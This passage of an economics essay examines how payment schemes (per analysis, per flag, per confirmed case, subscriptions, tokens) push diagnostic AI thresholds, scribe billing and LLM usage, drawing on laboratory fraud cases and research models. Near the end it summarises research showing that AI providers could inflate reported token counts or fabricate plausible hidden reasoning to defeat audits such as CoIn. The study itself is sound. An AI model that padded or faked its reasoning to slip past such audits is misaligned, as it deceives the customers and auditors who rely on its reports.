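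The same condition determines how likely disease should be in the last person flagged. Flagging someone whose chance of disease is *q* helps on balance if *qV* is larger than (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, if *q* is above *C*/(*V* + *C*). When *V* is 50 times *C*, this threshold is about 2%, twice the chance of disease among the people whom B flags and A does not.

The right side of the condition grows as the disease gets rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 people have it, the slope has to be at least 20, and threshold A is much too low. S would still do some good, since it would find 7 cases while raising about 200 false alarms. So a program can start to overflag with an unchanged threshold if a hospital runs it on healthier people. A fee per analysis can lead to overflagging indirectly, by encouraging hospitals to extend a program to groups for which its threshold is wrong.

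### What the developer earns at each threshold

Suppose the developer can set the program's threshold to A or B. The invented fees below would bring in broadly similar sums at threshold A. The last column shows how far use would have to fall for B to stop being more profitable than A.

| Fee basis | Income at A | Income at B | Gain from B | Fall in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
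| $50 per analysis | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | Any |
| $50 per analysis, with one repeat scan analysed after each flag | $529,000 | $564,000 | $35,000 | 6% |
| $400 per flag | $232,000 | $512,000 | $280,000 | 55% |
| Flat licence of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | None, unless the hospital cancels |
| $5,000 per confirmed case | $425,000 | $460,000 | $35,000 | 8% |
| $5,000 per confirmed case, minus $100 per false alarm | $375,500 | $341,200 | –$34,300 | A already earns more |

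The fee per flag gives the developer by far the strongest reason to choose B. The payer spends another $280,000 to find 7 more cases, or $40,000 a case, before paying for any follow-up. The developer would earn less from B only if hospitals cut their use of the program by more than half. Lowering the threshold below B would raise its income further, up to $4 million if the program flagged everybody. Fees per finding are more familiar in auditing than in diagnostic software.

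A plain fee per analysis rewards the developer for more scans, not more flags. If false alarms led hospitals to use the program on even 1% fewer scans, the developer would lose $5,000 by choosing B and gain nothing. If the program also analyses the scans that its own flags lead to, the developer earns a second fee, much as some clinics could collect a second CAD fee on a diagnostic mammogram. That gives the developer a small reason to prefer B, but a modest fall in use would remove it.

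A flat licence also pays the same at A and B, but the developer keeps whatever it doesn't spend on the product. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which discusses contracts for AI agents in general, notes that subscriptions can reward settling for lower quality to save costs, while payment per token (the unit of text that language models process) can reward wordiness. A diagnostic developer on a flat licence might put off retraining a program that has become less accurate on a hospital's new scanners.

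### Paying for confirmed cases and deducting for false alarms

Paying only for confirmed cases still rewards a lower threshold if false alarms cost the developer nothing, because each reduction that finds another case brings in more money. At $5,000 a case, flagging everybody would earn the full $500,000. *Teaming Up with AI* describes a similar proposal for recruitment, in which an employer pays a set amount for each successful candidate an AI system screens and another for each successful hire. Without a penalty for unsuitable candidates, the system would earn the most by putting nearly everyone forward.

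A deduction for each false alarm solves this. If the payer pays *v* for each confirmed case and deducts *c* for each false alarm, the developer's income per person scanned is

*pv* × sensitivity − (1 − *p*)*c* × false-positive rate

This has the same form as the patients' net benefit, so both are highest at the same threshold when *v*/*c* equals *V*/*C*. In the last row of the table the ratio is 50, and the developer earns more at A, which is also better for patients. Multiplying *v* and *c* by the same number changes how much the developer earns but not which threshold it prefers.

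*SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market in which AI agents take on tasks, uses the same algebra. An agent that earns *r* for a success and loses *L* for a failure should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above *L*/(*r* + *L*), which is 37.5% under the design's settings. If a success earned $5,000 and a failure lost $100, the cutoff would be about 2%, the same as the patients' cutoff above.

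The payer doesn't need to know about missed cases, because the developer already loses $5,000 for each one. This is an advantage because hospitals rarely follow up people whom a program has cleared. The contract also discourages some overuse. If a hospital ran the program at threshold A on the group with only 10 cases, the developer would lose about $7,500 and would have to tighten the threshold or turn the business down.

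How well the contract works depends on the ratio between the payment for a found case and the deduction for a false alarm, and patients, payers and doctors may disagree about how many false alarms a found case is worth. If the payer deducts $25 per false alarm instead of $100, the developer earns $430,300 at B and $412,625 at A, so it chooses B.

Overdiagnosis causes a subtler error. Suppose that finding a dangerous case is worth 120 false alarms and the payer sets its ratio to match. The 7 extra cases at B then earn the developer more than the 693 extra false alarms cost it, so it chooses B. But if, as before, 3 of the 7 are harmless disease, the other 4 are worth only 480 false alarms, fewer than the 693 added, and patients would have been better off at A. The payer would not see the problem in its claims, because all 7 count as true cases.

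The payer also needs reliable reports of which flags were false. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* that suggests how a payer could manage with spot checks. They consider an employee who checks an AI agent's work and may approve something defective. If the fine for approving a defect, multiplied by the chance that an audit catches it, equals the damage from the defect, the employee does the amount of checking that is best for everyone. By the same rule, a payer that audits one flag in ten would deduct $1,000 for each false alarm it finds, an average of $100 per false alarm. The proof assumes that the person paying the fine can afford it and doesn't mind risk. A small developer facing a few large deductions might instead set its threshold too high.

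### The hospital's income from follow-up

The hospital can also have a stake in the threshold. Suppose it earns a $150 margin on each follow-up scan or visit and every flag leads to one. It then makes $87,000 from follow-up at threshold A and $192,000 at threshold B. If it can choose the setting, it has a reason to choose B even under a flat licence that earns the developer nothing extra.

The developer can share in this gain. The hospital would pay up to $105,000 more for a licence to the program set at B than at A, so a developer competing for fee-for-service customers has a reason to offer B, even if its own contract contains no fee per analysis or per flag. Looking only at how developers are paid would therefore miss one of the main routes to overflagging.

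Capitation reverses the hospital's incentive. If each follow-up costs the hospital $150 and brings in no revenue, it loses $87,000 at A and $192,000 at B. It would gain by moving from A to B only if each of the 7 extra cases saved it more than $15,000 in later treatment. For a disease like stroke, where patients might well be better off at B, the hospital could set the threshold too high.

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, find the same reversal in a model of how doctors influence the rules for AI. A policymaker decides what share of cases to switch to care that uses AI, and how many of those cases a doctor must still review. Doctors' organisations lobby for rules that raise doctors' income, and the policymaker weighs that income against the benefit to patients. When doctors earn a margin on the fee for each review,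 the policymaker requires more reviews than patients would choose, and the excess is proportional to the margin. When doctors receive a fixed payment per case, each review takes time and brings in no income, so their lobbying pushes the number of reviews below the best level.

Some software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and passes the rest to a radiologist, so its threshold determines how many X-rays need a radiologist's review. Radiologists paid per report have a reason to want a low threshold, because it sends them more X-rays. Researchers have evaluated such software in Danish public hospitals, where doctors earn salaries and would lose no fee if it cleared more X-rays.

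The model also predicts underuse. Doctors at first gain from AI that helps them write a report they can still bill for, but lose once AI can replace the report altogether. In the numerical example, a doctor eventually saves 0.25 per case in working costs and loses 0.50 in fees. Fooken and colleagues conclude that doctors will then oppose the more capable software, and that patients will get too little of it if doctors can influence how widely payers adopt it. The numbers are illustrative, so the model shows the direction of these effects but not their size.

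### When false alarms are unpaid work

Often a radiologist looks at a flagged spot, sees nothing wrong and moves on, and no one can bill for a further service. Discoveries in Health Policy warns that automated screening may make abnormalities easier to find while greatly increasing the work of sorting through them. If dismissing a false alarm takes five minutes, the radiologists in the example spend about 41 unpaid hours on false alarms at threshold A and 99 at threshold B.

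Here a fee per analysis can work in patients' favour. Radiologists who find the program tiresome will press the hospital to switch it off or run it on fewer scans, and the developer loses $50 for each scan the program no longer analyses. If B led the hospital to stop using the program on a tenth of its scans, the developer would lose $50,000 compared with A. A developer on a flat licence faces the same pressure only when the contract comes up for renewal.

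The pressure can also make the threshold too strict. At threshold S the radiologists would spend only about 17 hours on false alarms, and they might like the program best there. But S misses 15 cases that A would find. If one found case is worth 50 false alarms, the net benefit is 3,302 at S and 3,755 at A, in units of one false alarm. Radiologists notice every false alarm and may never hear about a missed case, so the threshold that keeps them using the program could well be stricter than the one that is best for patients.

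Whether a false alarm brings in income or only takes up time depends on who deals with it. A radiologist who dismisses one loses five minutes, while a clinic that performs a biopsy because of one earns a fee. In a hospital that both reads scans and performs biopsies, managers may gain from flags that their radiologists resent.

### Adida and Dai's model of quality and use

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another. Payment may also affect how much a developer spends on making the program good. The best-known formal treatment comes from Elodie Adida of the University of California, Riverside, and Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University. Their 2025 paper, *Provider Payment Models for Generative AI in Healthcare*, models tools such as software that listens to a visit and writes the doctor's notes, and explicitly leaves out AI that influences diagnosis or treatment. Their 2026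 paper, *Provider Payment Models for Transformative Technologies in Healthcare*, extends the model to expensive technologies in general. Robotic surgery is their main example, but they expect the same problems with diagnostic AI.

In the 2025 model, the developer first chooses the tool's quality and a price per use, and the provider then decides which patients to use it on. Patients' complexity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each patient's benefit is proportional to their complexity times the tool's quality. The developer's costs rise with quality at an increasing rate. The provider cares about money and, to some extent, about patients.

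In Adida and Dai's example values for note-writing software, a patient's benefit is $13.80 × quality × complexity, and quality costs the developer $4.10 × quality² per patient. If the provider gives patients' benefit full weight and the insurer pays nothing, the provider uses the tool only on patients whose benefit exceeds the price. The developer's best price is half the benefit of the most complex patient, so half of the patients get the tool. The developer then maximises 3.45 × quality − 4.10 × quality², which gives a quality of 0.42. The best quality for society, if everyone gets the tool, is 0.84.

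Now suppose that the insurer pays the provider a fee for each use. If the fee is at least as high as the developer's price, the provider loses nothing by using the tool on everyone, however bad it is. The developer can then charge the full fee and spend next to nothing on quality. Applying the model's formulas to the example values gives:

| Insurer's fee per use | Quality | Share of patients | Developer's price | Benefit minus cost of quality, per patient |
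|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 50% | $2.90 | $1.45 |
| $1.00 | 0.41 | 59% | $3.31 | $1.66 |
| Just under $1.72 | 0.37 | 67% | $3.44 | $1.72 |
| $1.72 or more | Close to 0 | 100% | Same as the fee | About $0 |
| Best for society | 0.84 | 100% | – | $2.90 |

A small fee helps because the extra use outweighs the slight loss of quality. Once the fee passes $1.72, the developer earns more by selling a nearly worthless tool to everyone. Real developers would hesitate, since doctors would notice and competitors would offer something better. The model has a single developer and assumes that the provider will use a useless tool if it costs nothing to do so. The sudden collapse in quality probably results from those assumptions, but it is plausible that a guaranteed fee makes demand less sensitive to quality.

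The 2026 version adds a cost to the provider for each use, so some patients may be better off without the technology, and it allows the provider to benefit directly. A higher fee still increases use, but quality can rise with the fee at first and then fall once the fee has covered the provider's own costs. Overuse can occur with a generous fee, or even with no fee if the provider benefits enough from the technology.

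Adida and Dai's remedy combines a fee per use with a bonus for the tool's quality. In the note-writing example, a bonus of $6.90 per unit of quality leads the developer to choose a quality of 0.84. The 2026 formulas imply that the fee must also be about $5.81, or the developer would rather sell at a higher price to the more complex patients. The insurer would then pay about $11.60 per patient in total for a tool whose average benefit is $5.81. Adida and Dai don't count this against the scheme because payments move money between parties without changing society's total benefit, but an insurer with a fixed budget would probably object.

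They also compared the quality bonus with a bonus for each patient's benefit, which seems closer to what the payer wants. Because complex patients benefit most, the benefit bonus steers providers towards them, and the best such contract that keeps quality above zero reaches only two-thirds of patients. In the example based on robotic surgery, the quality bonus produced about 35% more net benefit and cost the payer about 30% less.

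A flat subscription does surprisingly well in the 2025 version. The provider pays once and then has no reason to ration the tool, so every patient gets it. If the provider gives patients' benefit full weight, the developer also chooses the best quality, and the insurer pays nothing. At half weight, quality is half as high. The 2026 version is less favourable. A developer that could charge an upfront fee would drop its per-use price to zero, but the result would still generally fall short of the best outcome. Many hospitals also couldn't afford a large upfront payment for something like a surgical robot.

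These models of quality leave out false alarms. In them, a tool of zero quality is useless but harmless, whereas a poor diagnostic program sends healthy people for biopsies. Adida and Dai have in mind features that a payer can verify, such as software updates, staff training and integration with a hospital's systems. If a payer instead measured a diagnostic program's quality by its sensitivity, the bonus would reward the lower threshold, B, which scores 92% against A's 85%. Averaging sensitivity and specificity wouldn't help, because both thresholds average 90%, even though A is better for patients at 50 to 1. A bonus that led to the right threshold would have to weigh true cases against false alarms as the payment for confirmed cases does.

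### Models in which someone sets a cutoff

Other recent models are closer to diagnosis but don't quite cover a developer's choice of threshold. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) study a firm that chooses how accurate its program is for two groups of patients, and a physician who decides when to use it. They find that if physicians earn money for using AI, requiring equal accuracy for both groups can increase inappropriate use. But their model assumes the program is equally likely to be right whichever treatment the patient needs, so sensitivity always equals specificity. The firm can make the program more or less accurate, but it can't trade missed cases for false alarms.

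*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) includes a cutoff, but the party that sets it is not the one that profits. A principal, such as a drug regulator, decides how strong the statistical evidence must be, and a company decides whether to submit its product to the test. If the standard is strict enough, companies with ineffective products don't apply, so the regulator approves none of them. The regulator can relax the standard until those companies would start applying, which lets through more good products and still no ineffective ones. Beyond that point, it has to weigh false approvals against missed ones, much as patients weigh false alarms against missed cases.

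This suggests that whoever earns income from flags shouldn't choose the threshold. If the payer set it, the payer could offer $400 per flag without tempting the developer to lower it. But fixing the score above which the program flags a scan wouldn't be enough, because the developer's software also produces the scores, and raising every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The payer would have to limit the share of healthy scans that the program may flag, and check that share on scans whose diagnosis it already knows. Letting the hospital choose the threshold would work only if the hospital doesn't profit from follow-up.

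## How revenue from use has shaped software and test design

A calculation can show what a company would gain by lowering a threshold, but not whether companies redesign their products for such gains. Much of the evidence on premise 4 comes from American fraud cases, because investigators can obtain forecasts and memos that companies would not publish.

### Extra blood tests on the order form

In the 1980s, American laboratories sold panels to doctors, which were fixed groups of blood tests they could order by ticking one box. Damon Clinical Laboratories had a panel called the LabScan, in which one machine ran more than a dozen tests on a single sample. In late 1987 Medicare announced that it would cut laboratory fees by almost 16%, and Damon expected to lose $800,000 in the first year.

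Damon responded to the fee cut by adding a test for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, to the LabScan. *United States of America v. William Thurston* (2004), the First Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the conviction of a Damon vice president, gives the figures. Doctors had asked for ferritin on 1% to 2% of their orders, but for the LabScan on at least 35% to 40%. In 1988 Medicare paid $24.05 for a LabScan and another $20.86 for ferritin. One laboratory forecast that its Medicare ferritin tests would rise from 25 a month to 1,946. Thurston's laboratories together expected about $1.16 million a year in extra Medicare payments, roughly twice what the fee cut would cost them.

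Damon's order form had a box for the LabScan, which now included ferritin, but none for a LabScan without it. Letters told doctors that ferritin came at no extra cost, which was true for the doctors, but Medicare paid more. Sales staff told some doctors who didn't want the test that leaving it out would cost more. Doctors could still write their request by hand or ask for a customised form, and some did. One family doctor testified to needing the test in less than 10% of the cases where Damon ran it.

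When health insurers paid by capitation, however, Damon worked with them to reduce the use of panels such as the LabScan, and one of its laboratories gave them an order form with a box for a LabScan without ferritin. The same company, selling the same test in the same years, designed different forms for customers who paid differently, which is good evidence that the payment method caused the difference in design.

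The case also shows that a company can sometimes make up for a fee cut by selling more, as a doctor with a target income might. Damon could do so because it found a way to sell tests doctors would not have asked for.

A jury convicted Thurston of conspiring to defraud Medicare, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, although Thurston testified that subordinates had made the key decisions. Damon itself had already pleaded guilty. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and HHS Highlight Latest Efforts to Fight Fraud by Clinical Laboratories* (1997), the government recovered more than $800 million from laboratories over several years, in cases that mostly followed the same pattern.

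| Company | Added tests at issue | Amount paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Laboratories (1992) | Cholesterol and iron | $111 million | Guilty plea |
| Metpath and Metwest (1993) | HDL cholesterol | $39.8 million | Settlement |
| Damon (1996) | Ferritin and others | $119 million | Guilty plea |
| Laboratory Corporation of America, for three companies it succeeded (1996) | Cholesterol and others | $187 million | One company pleaded guilty, and one entered a diversion programme instead of standing trial |
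| SmithKline Beecham (1997) | Eight tests, including ferritin and magnesium | $325 million | Civil settlement |

The Los Angeles Times' *2 Labs Agree to Pay $39.8 Million in Fraud Case* reports that doctors using Metwest, a Californian laboratory, had ordered an HDL cholesterol test with 8% of basic panels for Medicare patients at one site. After Metwest added the test to the panel and made the basic panel hard to order alone, the figure rose to 89%. Medicare paid about $12 more each time the test was included.

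An added cholesterol test cost Allied Clinical Laboratories $5 and brought in $13 from Medicare, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996), and Allied ran 22 of them in 11 months on a patient dying of AIDS. National Health Laboratories said in its defense that it had followed common industry practice, the newspaper reported in *Medical 'Marketing' at Public Expense*. This seems accurate, given how many of its competitors later settled.

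A similar design appeared later in urine drug testing. In 2015 Millennium Health agreed to pay $256 million, most of it over claims that it had billed for excessive drug tests since 2008. According to the Department of Justice's *Millennium Health Agrees to Pay $256 Million*, the company promoted "custom profiles" that sounded tailored to each patient but worked as standing orders for large numbers of tests. It also gave doctors free testing cups on condition that they sent the samples back for further paid testing. These allegations were settled without a finding of liability.

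None of the laboratories is known to have changed its threshold for an abnormal result, but adding a test produces more false alarms even if the threshold stays the same. Laboratories usually set the normal range to include about 95% of healthy people, so about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If all the patients in the ferritin forecast had been healthy, the 1,921 extra tests a month would have produced about 96 abnormal results. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company that sells hospitals one program for chest CTs and then runs several more billable programs on every scan by default.

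In December 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that laboratories can generally rely on a doctor's order as evidence that a test was necessary. A laboratory can lose this protection if it manipulates orders or uses misleading marketing to drive unnecessary testing, according to LexBlog's *First Circuit Holds That Labs Can Generally Rely on a Doctor's Order* (2026).

### A drug maker that paid for an alert

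Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, provided doctors with software for patient records. It made its money from drug advertising rather than software sales, as the law firm Dorsey (2020) notes. The software could display alerts while a doctor was seeing a patient, such as a reminder to ask about pain.

In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker to influence doctors' prescribing. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, it asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had told the drug maker that the extra prescriptions would give it a good return on its investment.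 Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included these payments.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made 13 other such arrangements, though there was no finding of liability. Drug companies allegedly chose the medical guidelines behind some alerts, set the criteria for when doctors would see them, and in some cases drafted the alerts' wording.

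Practice Fusion's deal with a drug maker is the closest known case to a company selling its threshold. The criteria for an alert determine which patients it covers, much as a threshold determines which scans a program flags, and the drug maker profited from what happened after the alert. Practice Fusion didn't need a fee per alert, because the value of the deal depended on the drug maker's expected sales. Follow-up income can likewise affect what a hospital will pay for a flat licence.

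A pain alert applies rules to a patient's record and does not estimate the chance of disease. The settlement documents don't compare how many patients met the alert's criteria with how many would have met sound ones. The case shows that a software company sold influence over its design to someone who profited from follow-up care, but it provides no measured rise in false alarms.

### Dental software and accepted treatment

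Dentists usually diagnose decay, drill the tooth and bill for the filling, so, like an orthopaedist who owns an MRI machine, they can profit from what they recommend. Companies such as Pearl and Overjet sell them software, generally by subscription, that marks possible decay and bone loss on X-rays. The companies promote it partly as a way to raise "case acceptance", the share of recommended treatments that patients agree to. A coloured outline around a dark spot can help persuade patients to accept a filling whether or not they need one.

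Two small trials have tested how such software affects dentists' judgement. Hugh Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 23 dentists to look for early decay on 24 X-rays, on which an expert panel had identified 65 early lesions and 241 healthy surfaces. Dentists without the software found 44.3% of the lesions and wrongly marked 3.7% of the healthy surfaces. Dentists with the software found 75.8% and wrongly marked 14.6%. On average, a dentist with the software therefore found about 20 more lesions and raised about 26 more false alarms.

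That could be a good trade, because the decay had not gone deeper than the enamel. Dentists can often treat such decay with fluoride and monitoring, so a false alarm does little harm if it leads to fluoride, but more if it leads to drilling. In a randomised trial by Mertens, Krois and colleagues (2021), 22 dentists read X-rays with and without a different program. With the software, their sensitivity rose from 72% to 81%, and their specificity did not change significantly. They also chose more treatments, both non-invasive and invasive.

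Some of the researchers in both trials had links to the company whose product they tested, so neither trial is fully independent. Both also used sets of images, so they couldn't measure how many extra fillings patients receive in a practice that earns money from each one. A better study, which nobody seems to have published, would track fillings per patient before and after practices bought the software and compare dentists paid by the procedure with salaried dentists.

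### Whether any developer has lowered a threshold for revenue

No public evidence shows a developer lowering a diagnostic threshold to earn more. The laboratories changed which tests doctors ordered by default, and Practice Fusion let a drug maker shape an alert. The dental trials show that software can raise false alarms, but they do not link its threshold to anyone's income. In computer-aided mammography, the one long-running product with an extra fee per exam, the fee did not depend on how many marks the software made.

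The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a lowered threshold would be hard to detect. Metwest's change was obvious in Medicare's records because orders for one test suddenly jumped. A developer that lowered a threshold could present the higher sensitivity as an improvement, and might believe it was one. Several of the laboratory cases began with an insider, but an insider at an AI company would have to show why colleagues chose a setting that also finds more disease.

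The laboratory and alert cases support a broader form of premise 4. When a design choice affected revenue, some companies chose the design that paid best and hid its consequences from doctors. These are selected cases, though, since companies that didn't do this don't appear in court records.

### Note-taking software sold by subscription

AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. Vendors commonly sell them by subscription, so they earn nothing extra from any one visit. Doximity gives its scribe to American doctors for free. If a tool's effect on billing depended only on how its developer is paid, we would expect scribes to have little effect.

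Their customers, however, earn more for complex visits. American doctors bill office visits at levels from 1 to 5, and the note has to justify the level. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* gives the example of a clinician who discusses a patient's chronic lung disease but forgets to write it down. A scribe records the discussion, which can raise the level of the visit. The higher bill is correct if the discussion mattered to the patient's care, but if it was a passing remark, the practice has billed for complexity that wasn't there, which is known as upcoding.

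Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that the vendor Ambience Healthcare has advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance", whereas earlier marketing for scribes stressed saving doctors' time. They argue that free scribes are pushing other vendors to compete on what happens after the transcript, including how well a note supports higher billing. A vendor's subscription income therefore depends indirectly on its customers' billing, which affects whether they renew.

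Three studies published in 2025 and 2026 give figures. Two of them measure billing in relative value units, Medicare's resource-weighted units of care.

| Study | Comparison | Change in visits | Change in billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California San Francisco, 2023 to 2025 | 698 doctors with a scribe and 867 without, before and after | 0.80 more a week | 1.81 more units a week |
| A large academic health network using Abridge | The same doctors before and after they got access, against doctors still waiting | 5 to 6 more a month | About 20% more units a month, and about 3 more visits a month at levels 4 and 5 |
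| Six health systems, 2018 to 2024 | None | Not reported | Share of visits at levels 4 and 5 up 12 to 20 points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones |

The San Francisco study is the easiest to interpret. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, calculate that the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. According to UCSF, total units rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%, so about half of the increase came from more visits and half from billing roughly 3% more per visit. Insurers did not reject more of the claims, which suggests that the notes met their standards, although insurers can't hear the conversation behind a note. Doctors chose whether to adopt a scribe, and those who did may have had other plans for raising their output. Holmgren and colleagues say further research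 is needed to establish whether the extra units reflect upcoding, more care or more accurate records.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found a much larger effect, using data from the vendor's platform and the network's records. They argue that the shift to levels 4 and 5 reflects care that doctors really gave, because a scribe records a visit more completely. But a more complete note would also raise the level even if the care hadn't changed. The extra visits are easier to accept as real, since a doctor who spends less time typing can see more people. Still, it's hard to see how five or six extra visits a month and a few more complex ones add up to 20% more output, unless many of the doctors see few patients.

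Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* reports the largest shifts but provides the weakest evidence about AI. The six health systems mostly adopted scribes late in the period, and the rules for choosing a visit's level changed in 2021. In Trilliant's own national figures, the share of established-patient office visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, which scribes can hardly explain. Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated systems, but companies and hospitals with the same incentive can move in the same direction without conspiring.

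Insurers have sought a sharper test in hospital care, where they pay more for an admission if the claim lists certain complications. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), analysts for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers compared hospitals where the diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth had grown by at least 30% with other hospitals. In the first group, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share with a blood transfusion, a common treatment for it, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Both shares barely changed in the other hospitals.

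Doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, so better recording of mild cases could produce the same pattern. The hospitals with rapid growth had also started at half the rate of the others, which suggests that they were missing cases at first. Better recording does not as easily explain the results at one hospital system, where the rate rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024, and fewer than 20% of the cases that the insurer audited met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The insurer picked this system because it was an outlier, so the audit is weak evidence about typical hospitals.

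This work's link to AI rests on timing, because Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals that used the software with hospitals that didn't. The same applies to the larger figure in the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing*, which estimates that about $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied" to aggressive AI-enabled coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. GAO concluded in 2026 that the effect of these tools on spending is uncertain and that their accuracy may be hard to verify.

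The evidence suffices to say that AI scribes raise billing somewhat, through more visits and slightly higher billing per visit. It doesn't show how much of the increase per visit is upcoding, or that any vendor tuned its product to produce that increase. Still, software sold for a flat subscription can clearly affect billing when the customer is paid per service.

### What makes a bill by the token grow

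Companies that sell general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and coding agents, usually charge business customers by the token, often a short word or part of a longer one. The customer pays one price for each token the model reads and a higher price for each token it writes. This resembles a fee per analysis, except that the seller's product determines how many tokens each request uses.

Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most major companies charge for all of this reasoning but show customers only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning. It gives an example request that used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. The table shows what such a request might cost with a 1,000-token question and a 500-token answer, at invented prices of $2 per million tokens read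 and $10 per million written.

| Request | Charge |
|---|---|
| Question and answer, no reasoning | 0.7 cents |
| Answer twice as long | 1.2 cents |
| Original answer, with 2,624 reasoning tokens | 3.3 cents |
| Original answer, with four times as much reasoning | 11.2 cents |

Hidden reasoning affects the bill far more than the length of the answer does. Many companies let customers choose how much reasoning a model does, but customers who never change the setting pay for the company's default.

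Agents, which carry out a task through many successive requests, add another cost because the model typically rereads the whole record of the task at each step. Suppose the record starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step. Over 10 steps the model reads 100,000 tokens, which costs 20 cents at $2 per million tokens. If a failed attempt leads to 5 more steps, the total rises to 225,000 tokens and 45 cents. The charge for reading more than doubles with 50% more steps, although many companies give a discount on text that the model has read before.

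Using more tokens often improves the work. A model that reasons for longer tends to solve harder problems, and an agent that retries may fix its own mistake. As with overuse in medicine, the extra tokens are excessive only if the improvement is worth less to the customer than the tokens cost. The default effort setting resembles a diagnostic threshold, because the company picks one level for everyone and its revenue may depend on that level. But customers can change the setting, run the same task at two levels and compare the results, which a patient can't do with a scan. It is not publicly known whether any company has raised a default to earn more.

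### Whether companies can inflate token counts

A company could also report more tokens than its model used, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*). A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer receives the same word either way and can't tell how many tokens the model used.

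In one model, a company's profit from an answer is the price per token times the number of tokens it reports, minus the cost of the tokens it actually generated. Reporting more tokens raises revenue but not cost, so a purely self-interested company would over-report.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then examined how much a company could overcharge without being caught if it had to disclose the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. Models commonly choose each token from a short list of likely candidates, so a token from outside the list would expose the false count. Finding the longest division of the text into tokens that passes this check is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a company can still overcharge with a simple method that splits some tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. On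 600 prompts, with a small open model set to give varied answers, this method overcharged by up to 11.2% when the list included candidates covering 99% of the probability. The figure fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. How much a customer can be overcharged thus depends heavily on technical settings, and over-reporting earns the company little when the list is short.

They prove that, if the price of an answer is the sum of prices for its parts, only a price based on its characters removes this incentive. "Damascus" would then cost the same however the company divided it. A fee per character prevents false counting but not wordiness, because the company would still earn more for a longer answer.

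Hidden reasoning makes it easier to report false token counts, because the customer can't see the text. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a company could commit what it calls token inflation, either by reporting a higher number or by adding filler to the reasoning. For agents, it also warns of "call inflation", in which a company would make extra calls to increase the bill. A customer who sees only the final result would struggle to tell these calls from genuine retries after a failed attempt.

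Researchers have proposed ways to audit the number of reasoning tokens a company reports. *CoIn* (2025) requires the company to commit to a cryptographic record of its reasoning tokens, and the auditor checks both their number and whether they are relevant to the answer. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three auditing schemes against dishonest companies and found that reusing or fabricating plausible reasoning could defeat CoIn while inflating the count by 1,469% on average. Against an audit based on statistical tests, the count could still be inflated by about 51%, even when the auditor could see all the reasoning. These audits are vulnerable because the company being audited supplies the evidence.

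These demonstrations show what a dishonest company could do, but not that any company has done it. The large AI companies would risk losing a lot of business if an employee revealed such a scheme. The incentive to let models run long is more worrying than the incentive to lie about the count, because a long answer or an unnecessary retry breaks no rule.

### Price competition and flat subscriptions

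Competition restrains some of this. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. A customer who can switch easily will leave a company whose model uses too many tokens for the same work.

Whether competition helps depends on which price customers compare. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that competition on the price per token can make over-reporting more tempting. A company that charges 20% less per token but reports 25% more tokens earns the same from each answer as an honest rival, and its lower advertised price attracts customers. The same arithmetic applies when a company reports tokens accurately but its model writes longer answers. Customers can avoid the problem by comparing the cost of a finished task, and some independent testers now publish what it costs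 to run each model through a full set of tests.

Flat subscriptions reverse the incentive. A chatbot subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays no more for a harder question, but each extra token adds to the company's computing bill. The company therefore saves money by giving shorter answers, doing less reasoning and using cheaper models. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers after some had kept its coding agent running around the clock. A company that sells the same model by subscription and per use has an incentive to do too little reasoning for subscribers and too much for business customers who pay per use.

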